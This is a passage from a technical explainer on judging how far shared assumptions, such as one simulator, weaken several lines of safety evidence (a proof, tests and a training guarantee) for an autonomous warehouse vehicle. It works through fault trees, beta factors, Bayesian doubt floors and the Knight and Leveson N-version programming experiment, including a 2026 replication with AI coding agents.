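An engineer who compared the three sensors would find that they work on different physical principles and perhaps come from different manufacturers. The coupling factor is the stopping distance, which is not part of any sensor. In the warehouse, a wet floor could likewise undermine the evidence from the proof, the tests and the training at once, because all three use the simulator's stopping distance.

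### An assumption matrix for the warehouse

To apply the method to evidence, an assessor has to decide what counts as a failure. For safety purposes, a line of evidence fails when it supports a false claim in the safety case. A test that wrongly reports a collision does not count, because it wastes time but does not lead anyone to accept a dangerous vehicle.

The root cause is then an error, such as a mistaken belief about how fast workers move. The coupling factor is whatever carried that error into several lines, such as the simulator.

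The assessor can turn the warehouse vehicle's assumption register into a matrix by giving each line of evidence a column and marking the assumptions it needs. The matrix has two extra rows because tests and training guarantees can be wrong by chance even if all their assumptions are true.

| Assumption | Proof | Tests | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No worker moves faster than two metres per second | ● | ● | ● |
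| 2. Traffic situations are about as common as in the simulator | | ● | ● |
| 3. The real vehicle brakes as well as the simulated one | ● | ● | ● |
| 4. The sensors detect every person within 15 metres | ● | ● | ● |
| 5. Keeping half a metre from people prevents dangerous failures | ● | ● | ● |
| 6. The test runs are independent | | ● | |
| 7. The training tasks meet the theorem's conditions | | | ● |
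| 8. The proof checker rejects unsafe controllers | ● | | |
| 9. The installed controller is the one the team examined | ● | ● | ● |
| 10. The warehouse stays the same | ● | ● | ● |
| 11. The test tasks were not unusually easy by chance | | ● | |
| 12. The training tasks were not unusually easy by chance | | | ● |

An assumption with three marks in its row can defeat all the evidence by itself. Assumptions with fewer marks can do so only in combination, and a fault tree shows which combinations are enough.

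### A fault tree for a false claim

The unwanted event at the top of the tree is that the claim is false although all three lines of evidence support it. For this to happen, something has to be wrong with the proof AND the tests AND the training guarantee. If the assessor writes this out and moves the shared assumptions to the top, the tree looks like this:

```
Claim false although all the evidence supports it
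└─ OR
   ├─ Assumption 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 or 10 is false
   └─ AND
      ├─ Assumption 8 is false
      └─ OR
         ├─ Assumption 2 is false
         └─ AND
            ├─ Assumption 6 or 11 is false
            └─ Assumption 7 or 12 is false
```

In this tree, an assumption is "false" if it is wrong by enough to hide a dangerous failure rate above the claimed limit. If a worker runs once a year and the vehicle brakes in time, assumption 1 is false in the ordinary sense, but the claim about the vehicle may still be true.

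Six assumptions are each enough to defeat the whole case:

- Assumption 1, if workers run across the aisles at the end of a shift.
- Assumption 3, if the floor is wet and the vehicle takes longer to stop.
- Assumption 4, if shelves hide people from the sensors.
- Assumption 5, if half a metre is too little room when a pallet sticks out.
- Assumption 9, if an update has replaced the controller.
- Assumption 10, if the managers have added shelves at a crossing.

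In the next smallest combination, the simulator's traffic frequencies are wrong and the proof checker has accepted an unsafe controller. All the other combinations require three separate errors or chance events.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose the assessor gives each of the six shared assumptions a 1% chance of being false. Together they contribute at most 6% doubt, even if they depend on one another. Suppose also that assumption 8 has a 1% chance of being false and assumption 2 a 5% chance. If these two are independent, they contribute 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. If the tests and the training each have a 2% chance of a separate problem, the combinations of three contribute 0.0004%.

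Nearly all the doubt comes from single assumptions. A second proof checker could remove at most about 0.05 percentage points of it, while filming a few shift changes might remove most of a percentage point and, in this case, is also much cheaper.

The tree treats each assumption as either true or false, so it can miss small errors that add up. Running workers might cause 0.4 dangerous failures per 1,000 tasks, wet floors another 0.4 and hidden people another 0.4. None of these alone would make the claim of fewer than one failure per 1,000 false, but together they would cause 1.2. To account for this, an assessor can give each assumption a share of the permitted failure rate and check that the shares add up to less than the limit.

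A fault tree also includes only the events that the analysts thought of. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an accident in September 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. Protective devices designed for that maximum would all have been too small for the same reason, however many there were. The accident led to a reassessment of the scenario and changes to the protective measures.

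In addition to the six single assumptions, the assessor should therefore include the event that all three lines depend on a false assumption that nobody has listed. The probability of this event is hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to setting its probability to zero.

### Couplings that a register can miss

People fill in a register by asking what each line of evidence assumes about the vehicle and the warehouse, so they can miss shared dependencies that come from how the evidence was produced. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, points out that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or power. Lines of evidence can share dependencies in a similar way.

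One shared assumption is a single reading of the specification. Suppose the safety rules require the vehicle to "keep half a metre from people". The proof team, the test team and the training team each ask the same safety engineer what this means, and the engineer tells them to measure from the vehicle's body. Nobody considers that some pallets stick out by 40 centimetres. The three teams then write separate software containing the same mistake. The BETAPLUS question about separate requirements and people who do not communicate would have exposed this coupling, although a team that never speaks to the others may also misunderstand the job.

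Using one AI model to both write and judge evidence is a newer source of shared assumptions. The developers might ask a language model to invent difficult traffic situations, then have it decide from the logs whether each run was safe. If the model tends to treat a person kneeling to pick up a box as an object, it may write few situations with kneeling workers and also overlook near misses with them. If the model also writes the formal specification, the proof could have the same blind spot. Using two models from different companies would be better, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

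Shared data can make a check look stronger than it is. In the warehouse, the team has two weeks of video that includes no shift changes. If the team builds the simulator from one week and checks it against the other, the simulator's worker speeds will closely match those in the second week. But the check can't show whether the simulator is accurate during shift changes, because neither week includes one.

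A shared toolchain is harder to notice, because engineers rarely think of a software library as an assumption. The environment model, the test oracle and the training reward might all use one geometry library to calculate the distance between the vehicle and a worker. If the library measured from the centre of the worker's body and ignored an outstretched arm, all three would contain the same error, even though no team had copied another's code.

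An error in one line of evidence can also carry over into another. The proof may take its braking distance from the test team's measurements, so a badly calibrated speed sensor in the tests would also make the proof wrong. Reliability engineers call this a cascading failure, and Hauge and colleagues deliberately left such failures out of their study. An analysis of safety-case evidence should include them, because one error still defeats two lines of evidence.

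To find these couplings, the assessor can take each pair of lines and trace both back to the documents, people, data, software and AI models that produced them. With three lines, there are only three pairs to check. If both lines in a pair share a source, the assessor can ask what mistake in it would let both support a false claim. If there is a plausible one, the assumption that it hasn't happened belongs in the register and in a new row of the matrix.

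### Whether beta values can carry over to evidence

Nothing in the hardware records supports applying a β of 10% or 20% from industry to proofs and tests. The IEC method covers hardware failures. Hauge and colleagues also left out the logic units that process the sensors' signals, partly because the installations did not label those units well enough to trace their failures. The failures most like mistakes in evidence are mistakes in software and specifications, and the available β values mostly provide little information about these.

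Valve failures are also much easier to count than assumptions shared within a safety case. An installation has many similar valves, workers test them about once a year, and a valve that does not close has clearly failed. A safety case may have only one proof and one test campaign, both for a single system. No annual test checks whether they share a false assumption, so an error may stay hidden until somebody gets hurt.

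The beta-factor model also works poorly when the lines of evidence are unequal, because no single β can describe the different overlaps that the matrix shows. In the invented figures for the warehouse, the proof has about 7% doubt, of which 6 percentage points come from assumptions that all three lines share. This would make β about 86%. The tests have about 13% doubt, of which they share roughly 85% with the training guarantee but only 46% with the proof.

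No comparable record appears to exist for AI evidence. It would list cases in which several lines of evidence supported a claim that later proved false, with details of which lines missed the problem and what those lines had in common. The SHOLIS comparison of proof with testing covered only one project, and Fonseca and colleagues did not measure how often a proof and a separate test campaign missed the same bug.

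A small record would leave a lot of uncertainty. If developers had 20 cases in which a proof had supported a false claim, and the tests had missed the same problem in two of them, the best estimate of the shared fraction would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%.

When Hauge and colleagues found a failure caused by a mistake in design, installation or maintenance, they asked whether the same mistake could have disabled other components at about the same time. If so, they recorded it as a potential common-cause failure. Potential failures should count less than actual ones when estimating β, but they reveal weaknesses. An AI developer could do the same with every error it finds in its own evidence, without waiting for an accident. For example, if somebody discovers that the simulator's brakes are too strong, the developer would record which lines of evidence had relied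 on those brakes and whether any line had given a warning.

Until such records exist, the beta-factor model is more useful for checking somebody else's confidence than for producing a new figure. Suppose a developer has three lines of evidence, each with 10% doubt, and reports 99% confidence in the claim. Treating the doubts like failure probabilities, the combined doubt is

0.1β + (0.1 × (1 − β))³

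This stays below 1% only if β is below about 9%. The developer is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the fraction of doubt shared by the three lines is smaller than the fraction of failures shared by pairs of shutdown valves. If all three lines rely on one simulator, the developer should have to justify this assumption.

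## Calculating what each further line of evidence adds

The assumption matrix shows which assumptions the lines of evidence share, but not how much confidence a second or third line adds. Assessors can calculate that with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They have to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the evidence is almost as probable either way, it should barely change their confidence in the claim.

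### One shared assumption in the warehouse

Let A be the assumption that the simulator represents the warehouse's traffic well enough. A line of evidence passes if it supports the claim, for example because the proof succeeds or the tests finish without a dangerous failure. Suppose the assessor believes the following:

- Before any evidence arrives, the claim is as likely to be false as true, whether or not A holds.
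- A holds with probability 0.95.
- If the claim is true, every line passes.
- If the claim is false and A holds, each line passes by mistake with probability 0.05, independently of the others.
- If the claim is false and A fails, every line passes, because the dangerous situations never occur in the simulator.

If the claim is false, the probability that k lines all pass is then

m = 0.95 × 0.05ᵏ + 0.05

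where the final 0.05 is the contribution of a bad simulator. If the claim is true, the probability is 1. Since the claim started out equally likely to be true or false, Bayes' rule gives

doubt after k passes = m / (1 + m)

For one line, m is 0.0475 + 0.05 = 0.0975, and the doubt is 0.0975 / 1.0975, or 8.9%.

Suppose instead that each line had its own assumption, for example about a simulator that a different team had built from different data. If each assumption also had a 0.95 chance of holding, independently of the others, m would be 0.0975ᵏ.

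| Lines that pass | Doubt if they share A | Doubt if their assumptions are separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Two | 5.0% | 0.94% |
| Three | 4.8% | 0.09% |

With separate assumptions, each extra line cuts the doubt to about a tenth of its previous level. With a shared assumption, the third line removes only 0.2 percentage points, and the final doubt is about 50 times as high as with separate assumptions. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) similarly multiplies doubts only when the lines are independent, and treats a line as adding nothing if another line already covers everything it does.

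It makes no difference which line comes third. The training guarantee adds almost nothing when it comes last, but it would have reduced the doubt from 50% to 8.9% if it had come first. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that it is poor evidence.

### The floor on doubt

As k grows, 0.05ᵏ shrinks towards zero but the final 0.05 stays the same. The doubt can therefore never fall below 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.76%, however many lines of evidence pass. Two lines already bring it close to this minimum, so a third adds little, much as a third valve hardly helped in the beta-factor model.

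*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of such a floor from cryptography. Some security systems need large prime numbers, and the Rabin-Miller test checks whether a number is prime. A prime always passes, but a number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so its probability of passing 64 rounds should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or less than one in 10³⁸.

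But a computer's memory occasionally changes a single bit by accident, and such a change could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this as 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. If p is that probability, a number that is not prime passes k rounds with a probability of up to

4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

which never falls below p. The real risk is more than 10²⁴ times what the mathematics of the test suggests. Additional rounds cannot reduce it, because they all run on the same faulty program, but memory that corrects its own errors can.

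### Why three passes raise the doubt about the simulator

Three passes raise the probability that A is false from 5% to 9.5%. This may seem odd, since a team whose proof, tests and training guarantee all agree would probably trust its simulator more.

Of 1,000 hypothetical warehouses that match the assessor's beliefs, 50 have a bad simulator, and all three lines of evidence pass in all 50. The other 950 have a good simulator. The claim is true in 475 of these, and all three lines pass. It is false in the other 475, and at least one line nearly always fails. If all three lines pass, about 525 warehouses remain possible, and the simulator is bad in 50 of them, or 9.5%.

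A good simulator often exposes a false claim and a bad one never does, so clean results are about twice as likely with a bad simulator.

The floor comes from the 50 warehouses with bad simulators. The evidence there is uninformative, so the claim is still false in half of them. Those 25 are 4.8% of the 525 and account for almost all the remaining doubt.

To reduce that doubt, the team needs evidence about A that does not come from the simulator, such as video of the real warehouse during shift changes. If such evidence raised the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.99, the doubt after three passes would fall from 4.8% to 1.0%, whereas the third line of evidence reduced it by only 0.2 percentage points.

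### What the result depends on

All the inputs are judgements, so an assessor should find out which of them matter. Changing one belief at a time gives these results:

| Changed belief | Doubt after three passes |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| If A holds, each line misses a false claim one time in 100, instead of one in 20 | 4.8% |
| If A holds, each line misses a false claim one time in five | 5.4% |
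| A holds with probability 0.99 | 1.0% |
| A holds with probability 0.90 | 9.1% |
| The doubt before any evidence is 10% | 0.55% |
| The doubt before any evidence is 90% | 31% |
| The doubt before any evidence is 90% if A fails, but still 50% if A holds | 8.6% |
| If A fails, each line still detects a false claim half the time | 0.63% |

The final doubt depends much more on the probability of A than on the quality of the individual lines. If each line missed a false claim one time in five instead of one time in 100, the doubt would rise by less than a percentage point. But if the assessor can only say that the probability of A is between 0.90 and 0.99, the doubt could be anywhere from 1.0% to 9.1%.

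The starting doubt also matters a great deal. Someone who began with 90% doubt, perhaps because earlier vehicles from the same company had hit people, should still have 31% doubt after three passes. If d is the starting doubt and u the doubt about A, the floor is

du / (du + 1 − d)

The example favors the developers by assuming that a bad simulator doesn't make the claim more likely to be false. If workers run and the controller has never encountered a running worker, the vehicle is more likely to be dangerous, and its faults are harder to find. Allowing for this nearly doubles the doubt, to 8.6%.

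The doubt in the last row has no floor. Lines of evidence that depend only partly on the simulator can reveal a false claim even when A fails, so each extra pass keeps reducing the doubt. An assessor therefore needs to know whether each line uses the shared assumption and what it would have shown if that assumption were false.

Bloomfield and Littlewood find a similar limit without using a starting doubt. Suppose a test campaign would leave 1% doubt if its assumptions were certain, but the assumptions have a 1% chance of being false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt rises to about 2%. More tests can remove the doubt due to limited testing, but not the doubt about the assumptions.

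For two lines, their formulas depend on how often both sets of assumptions are false together. Suppose each set has a 10% chance of being false, and a test campaign with true assumptions gives 90% confidence. A single campaign then gives 81%, and a proof by itself gives 90%. The combinations give:

| Probability that both sets are false | Two test campaigns | A proof and a test campaign |
|---|---|---|
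| 1%, as if independent | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10%, always false together | 81% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the second line of evidence adds nothing. These figures are meant to be cautious, so two sound test campaigns, for instance, count for no more than one. But they are not cautious enough in one respect, because the formulas use the same doubt about the assumptions before and after the evidence arrives. In the warehouse, that doubt rose from 5% to 9.5%, so an assessor applying the formulas there should use 9.5%.

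### A network for a proof and a test campaign

The warehouse calculation treats the shared assumption as one thing that either holds or fails. In practice, two lines may rely on assumptions that differ but tend to be false together, such as a proof's specification and a test campaign's oracle. Littlewood and Wright represent this case with a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain facts with a record of which ones directly influence which others. The network has six parts:

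| Part of the network | What directly influences it |
|---|---|
| Z: the specification is correct or not | Nothing else in the network |
| O: the test oracle is correct or not | The specification |
| s: the system's true failure rate | The specification |
| The proof succeeds or not | The failure rate and the specification |
| The tests pass or not | The failure rate and the oracle |
| The assessor accepts the claim or not | The results of the proof and the tests |

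Littlewood and Wright deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about errors. If the specification is wrong, the proof always succeeds, and if the oracle is wrong, the tests always pass. If the oracle is right, a system with failure rate s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The probability of a particular failure rate together with two good results is then

Σ P(Z, O) × P(s | Z) × P(proof succeeds | s, Z) × P(tests pass | s, O)

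where Σ means adding up the four combinations of a right or wrong specification and a right or wrong oracle. To find the doubt about a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, one adds this up for every s above 0.001 and divides by the total for every s.

In one of their examples, the assessor gives these probabilities to the four combinations:

| | Oracle right | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
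| Specification right | 25% | 40% |
| Specification wrong | 25% | 10% |

The successful proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and so do 4,602 failure-free tests alone. Together they leave a doubt of 0.045, which is a useful improvement but still about three times the 0.0144 from multiplying 0.12 by 0.12.

Multiplying the two figures of 0.12 would understate the remaining doubt even if the lines of evidence were unrelated. The assessor in this example began with only about 20% doubt, and both figures already include that initial confidence, so multiplying them counts it twice. Under Bayes' rule, two unrelated lines of this strength would leave about 7% doubt.

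The example does better than 7% because of what the assessor believes about the specification and the oracle. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, so if the errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability 17.5%. The assessor gives this only 10%. In other words, the assessor thinks that an error in one makes an error in the other less likely, although Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite in practice. (They give the covariance, which measures how far the two tend to be right or wrong together, as 0.075, but these probabilities make it −0.075.)

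Changing only this belief and recalculating with their formula gives:

| Probability that both are wrong | Doubt from proof alone | Doubt from tests alone | Doubt from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the example | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 17.5%, independent | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 25%, errors tend to occur together | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

The individual lines of evidence look almost the same in every row, so an assessor who examined them separately could not tell which row applied. The gain is similarly modest in another of their examples, in which the errors do tend to occur together. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, the tests alone leave 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062.

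The effect can be much larger in a setting where the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and a proof against a correct specification never makes a mistake. After the proof and the tests both succeed, the doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in that case. The proof alone also leaves a doubt of 0.098, so the tests have then added nothing.

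Moving even one percentage point, rather than the full 20%, from "specification wrong, oracle right" to "both wrong" raises the doubt from 0.00022 to about 0.006. An assessor would need excellent evidence to say that the probability of both being wrong is zero rather than 1%.

The model assumes that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, so it leaves out the main concern in the warehouse case, which is whether the simulator is accurate. To include it, an assessor would add the simulator's accuracy to the network as an influence on both the proof and the tests. The doubt could then be higher than these examples suggest.

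### When good results lower confidence

In the warehouse calculation, a true claim always passes the test, so a pass can never increase doubt about the claim. A real test can fail even when the claim is true. For example, a vehicle that averages one dangerous failure per 2,000 tasks satisfies the claim of fewer than one per 1,000, but it has only about a 10% chance of completing 4,602 tasks without a failure.

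Suppose that, with a good simulator, a vehicle that satisfies the claim passes each check four times in five. With a bad simulator, every vehicle still passes every check. If the other beliefs stay the same, the doubt is 10.7% after one pass and 7.4% after two, but it rises to 8.5% after three and about 25% after ten. Even a safe vehicle would be unlikely to pass ten checks in a row with a good simulator, so a bad simulator becomes more plausible.

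Gunn and colleagues found this effect in a model of police identity parades. In the experiments they used, witnesses picked out the real culprit 52% of the time, and an innocent suspect would be chosen about 13% of the time. They supposed that one parade in 100 is biased, and that each witness at a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the parade, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Beyond the third, each further witness who agrees is mostly evidence that the parade was biased.

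In an example from Littlewood and Wright, an assessor starts with 99.6% confidence that a system fails less than once per 1,000 demands. The system then completes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

This assessor expected a system built to a correct specification to fail about once in 2,500 demands, which satisfies the claim but would normally produce about seven failures in the tests that were run. A run with no failures had less than a 1% chance if the oracle was correct, but was certain if the oracle was incorrect. The clean run raises the assessor's probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the claim also falls, because the assessor believes that a wrong oracle often accompanies a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification leads to an unreliable system.

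Adding a successful proof can also lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 clean tests alone give 99.96% confidence, and a successful proof alone raises the starting confidence from 80% to 96.6%. Together, they give only 96.7%. The assessor thought that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification would be free of faults, and that attempts to prove the others correct would almost always fail. A successful proof was therefore surprising, and a wrong specification could explain it.

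Littlewood and Wright chose numbers to show that these reversals are possible, and say that their results are neutral on whether real experts' beliefs would produce them. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful proof reduced confidence when each was supportive by itself. For a claim that the system never fails, they proved that clean tests cannot reduce confidence, since a perfect system always passes. Still, the examples suggest that, before seeing the results, the assessor should write down how many failures to expect. If the assessor expected seven failures and the tests find none, somebody should check the test oracle.

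In philosophy of science, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) showed that evidence from several sources does not always support a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from one source. Suppose that an instrument has an 80% chance of being broken, and that a broken instrument gives a positive result one time in ten, whether or not the hypothesis is true, while a working one is always right. If the hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being false, two positive results from one instrument reduce that chance to 3.7%, while one positive result from each of two independent instruments reduces it only to 7.5%. A broken instrument would rarely give two positive results, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument works.

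Osimani and Landes argue in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that how much a further line of evidence adds depends on how one models unreliability. A source that gives random results differs from one biased towards positive results, and a biased source may still respond to the truth to some extent. That possibility helps little in the warehouse case. A simulator that includes no running workers makes every line of evidence more likely to pass, so agreement between the lines is not evidence that the simulator is accurate.

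### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some safety arguments conclude that a disaster is extremely improbable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A now means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

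Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed, the total probability of disaster is just over one in a million. This is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

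A training guarantee can mislead people if its stated chance of error leaves out the chance that its assumptions are false. In a generalisation bound, reducing δ, the allowance for unusually easy training tasks, takes relatively few extra tasks. For a single candidate controller and a limit of one in 1,000, lowering δ from one in 100 to one in a billion takes about 20,700 tasks instead of 4,605. A safety case could then report a one in a billion chance that the bound is wrong. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that a bug repeated some of the training tasks, δ is almost useless for judging how far to trust the bound.

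Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three groups: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and an incorrect calculation. If errors in calculation are independent of the other two, the probability that the argument is sound is

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

If these are 0.999, 0.95 and 0.99 for the warehouse proof, the chance of a flaw is about 6.0%. A proof checker that made calculation errors almost impossible would reduce it only to about 5.1%, because most of the doubt comes from the simulator, which is part of the model.

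It is hard to establish how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted, but acknowledge that error rates may differ between fields. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the chance of an error in the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment may be as high as one in ten or one in 100.

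One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, other researchers noticed that the safety argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which people would observe even if they had just been lucky. Correcting this flaw gave an even lower limit of one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was apparently still right.

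P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, matters as much as the chance of a flaw and is usually the hardest part to estimate. Even if the argument is flawed, the extra risk may be negligible if the assessor has other reasons to think that the disaster could not happen.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported probability is extremely small, a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the true probability is higher than lower, because almost any other figure would be higher. For moderate risks the correction is small, and might change 10% to 10.001%. They calculate that even if their own argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one in a billion report should still lead to an estimate of about one in ten million.

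Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk from a flaw, because both arguments then have to fail. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for taking this approach to black holes. Its first argument was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second, in case the first was wrong, was that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge. The third, in case both failed, was that the long lives of certain dense stars ruled out the dangerous kinds.

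Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, apply similar reasoning to engineering claims. If an assessor has doubt x that a system's failure rate is below y, and knows nothing else about the rate, the probability that the system fails on the next demand could be as high as

x + y − xy

This is the worst case, in which a system that does not satisfy the claim fails every time. Suppose the assessor needs this probability to be below one in 1,000 and has evidence for a failure rate below one in 10,000. The evidence has to give 99.91% confidence in that lower rate, because a doubt of 0.0009 accounts for nine tenths of the permitted probability.

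With the 4.8% doubt that remained in the warehouse example after three passes, this worst case gives a 4.9% chance of a dangerous failure on the next task, almost 50 times the claimed limit. This is unrealistically pessimistic, because a vehicle that endangered someone on every trip would be taken out of service within hours. If the developers could show that the failure rate was at most one in 100 even if the claim was false, the chance would fall to about 1.4 in 1,000. About 460 supervised deliveries in the real warehouse without a dangerous failure would support that weaker limit with 99% confidence, without relying on the simulator.

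## Why separately produced evidence can still fail together

An assessor could name the cause of every dependence described so far, whether it was a simulator, a software library or one engineer's reading of a rule. But lines of evidence can also fail together when they share no written assumption, because some situations are hard for everyone. Two doctors who trained in different countries and never speak to each other will both tend to miss a faint fracture on the same X-ray.

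Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s because of a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and follows the majority. If two programs each failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, they would fail together on one input in a million.

### Difficulty functions

A program that fails on a particular input fails on it every time. We can still speak of its probability of failure because, as *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains, we don't know which inputs will arrive. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) also accounts for uncertainty about which program a team will write. It considers the whole population of programmers who might do the job, and defines θ(x) as the proportion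 whose program would fail on input x. Later researchers call θ the difficulty function.

Two teams that work in complete isolation amount to two independent draws from this population. On any one input x, both programs therefore fail with probability θ(x)². The probability of a double failure in use is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs that arrive. Since the variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean,

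P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs. E[θ] is the failure probability of an average program, so (E[θ])² is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult. In any realistic case, programs from isolated teams will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

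Suppose two teams separately write programs that detect people for the warehouse vehicle. In 99% of tasks, each program has a 0.1% chance of missing somebody. In the other 1%, a pallet partly hides the person, and the chance is 20%. Then

average failure probability = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003

probability that both fail = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0004

If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be about 0.000009, so double failures are some 45 times as common as independence would predict. If one program misses somebody, the other has a 13% chance of missing them too, compared with 0.3% in general. The programs are conditionally independent given the task, just as Anna and Ben were given the state of the railway line, but a failure of one program is a sign that the task was hard, and so that the other is more likely to fail.

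The formula averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might write. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* that one pair may never fail together, while in another each program fails whenever the other does.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

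P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the warehouse, the second team might use a method that detects partly hidden people well but has a 20% chance of missing somebody in the glare near the loading doors, where another 1% of tasks take place. Each program still misses somebody in about 0.3% of tasks, but both miss in only 0.0005%. This is a little better than if their failures were independent, and about 80 times better than if both programs had the same weakness.

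In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) consider negative covariance unlikely for programs written by different methods. Even so, combining two equally good methods is never worse on average than using one of them twice.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, which required a lot of geometry.

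Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for every program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and, for each input, compared 241 output values with those of a program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that independent failures would have coincided on only 127 inputs on average. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

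The same counts show that a second program was still worth having. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million. That is roughly 36 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but less than a fiftieth of the average program's failure rate.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults came from a defect in the specification, and programs from the two universities often failed together.

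Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students argued that the programmers had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that the experiment's programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. It also says that the critics counted identical faults instead of checking how often programs failed on the same input. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. In a safety case, a proof and a test campaign could likewise contain quite different mistakes and still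 both miss the same danger.

The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but a NASA experiment supports it. The experiment used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. Its analysts, who included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A stricter process might still have led to fewer shared failures, but nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment.

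In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
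| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

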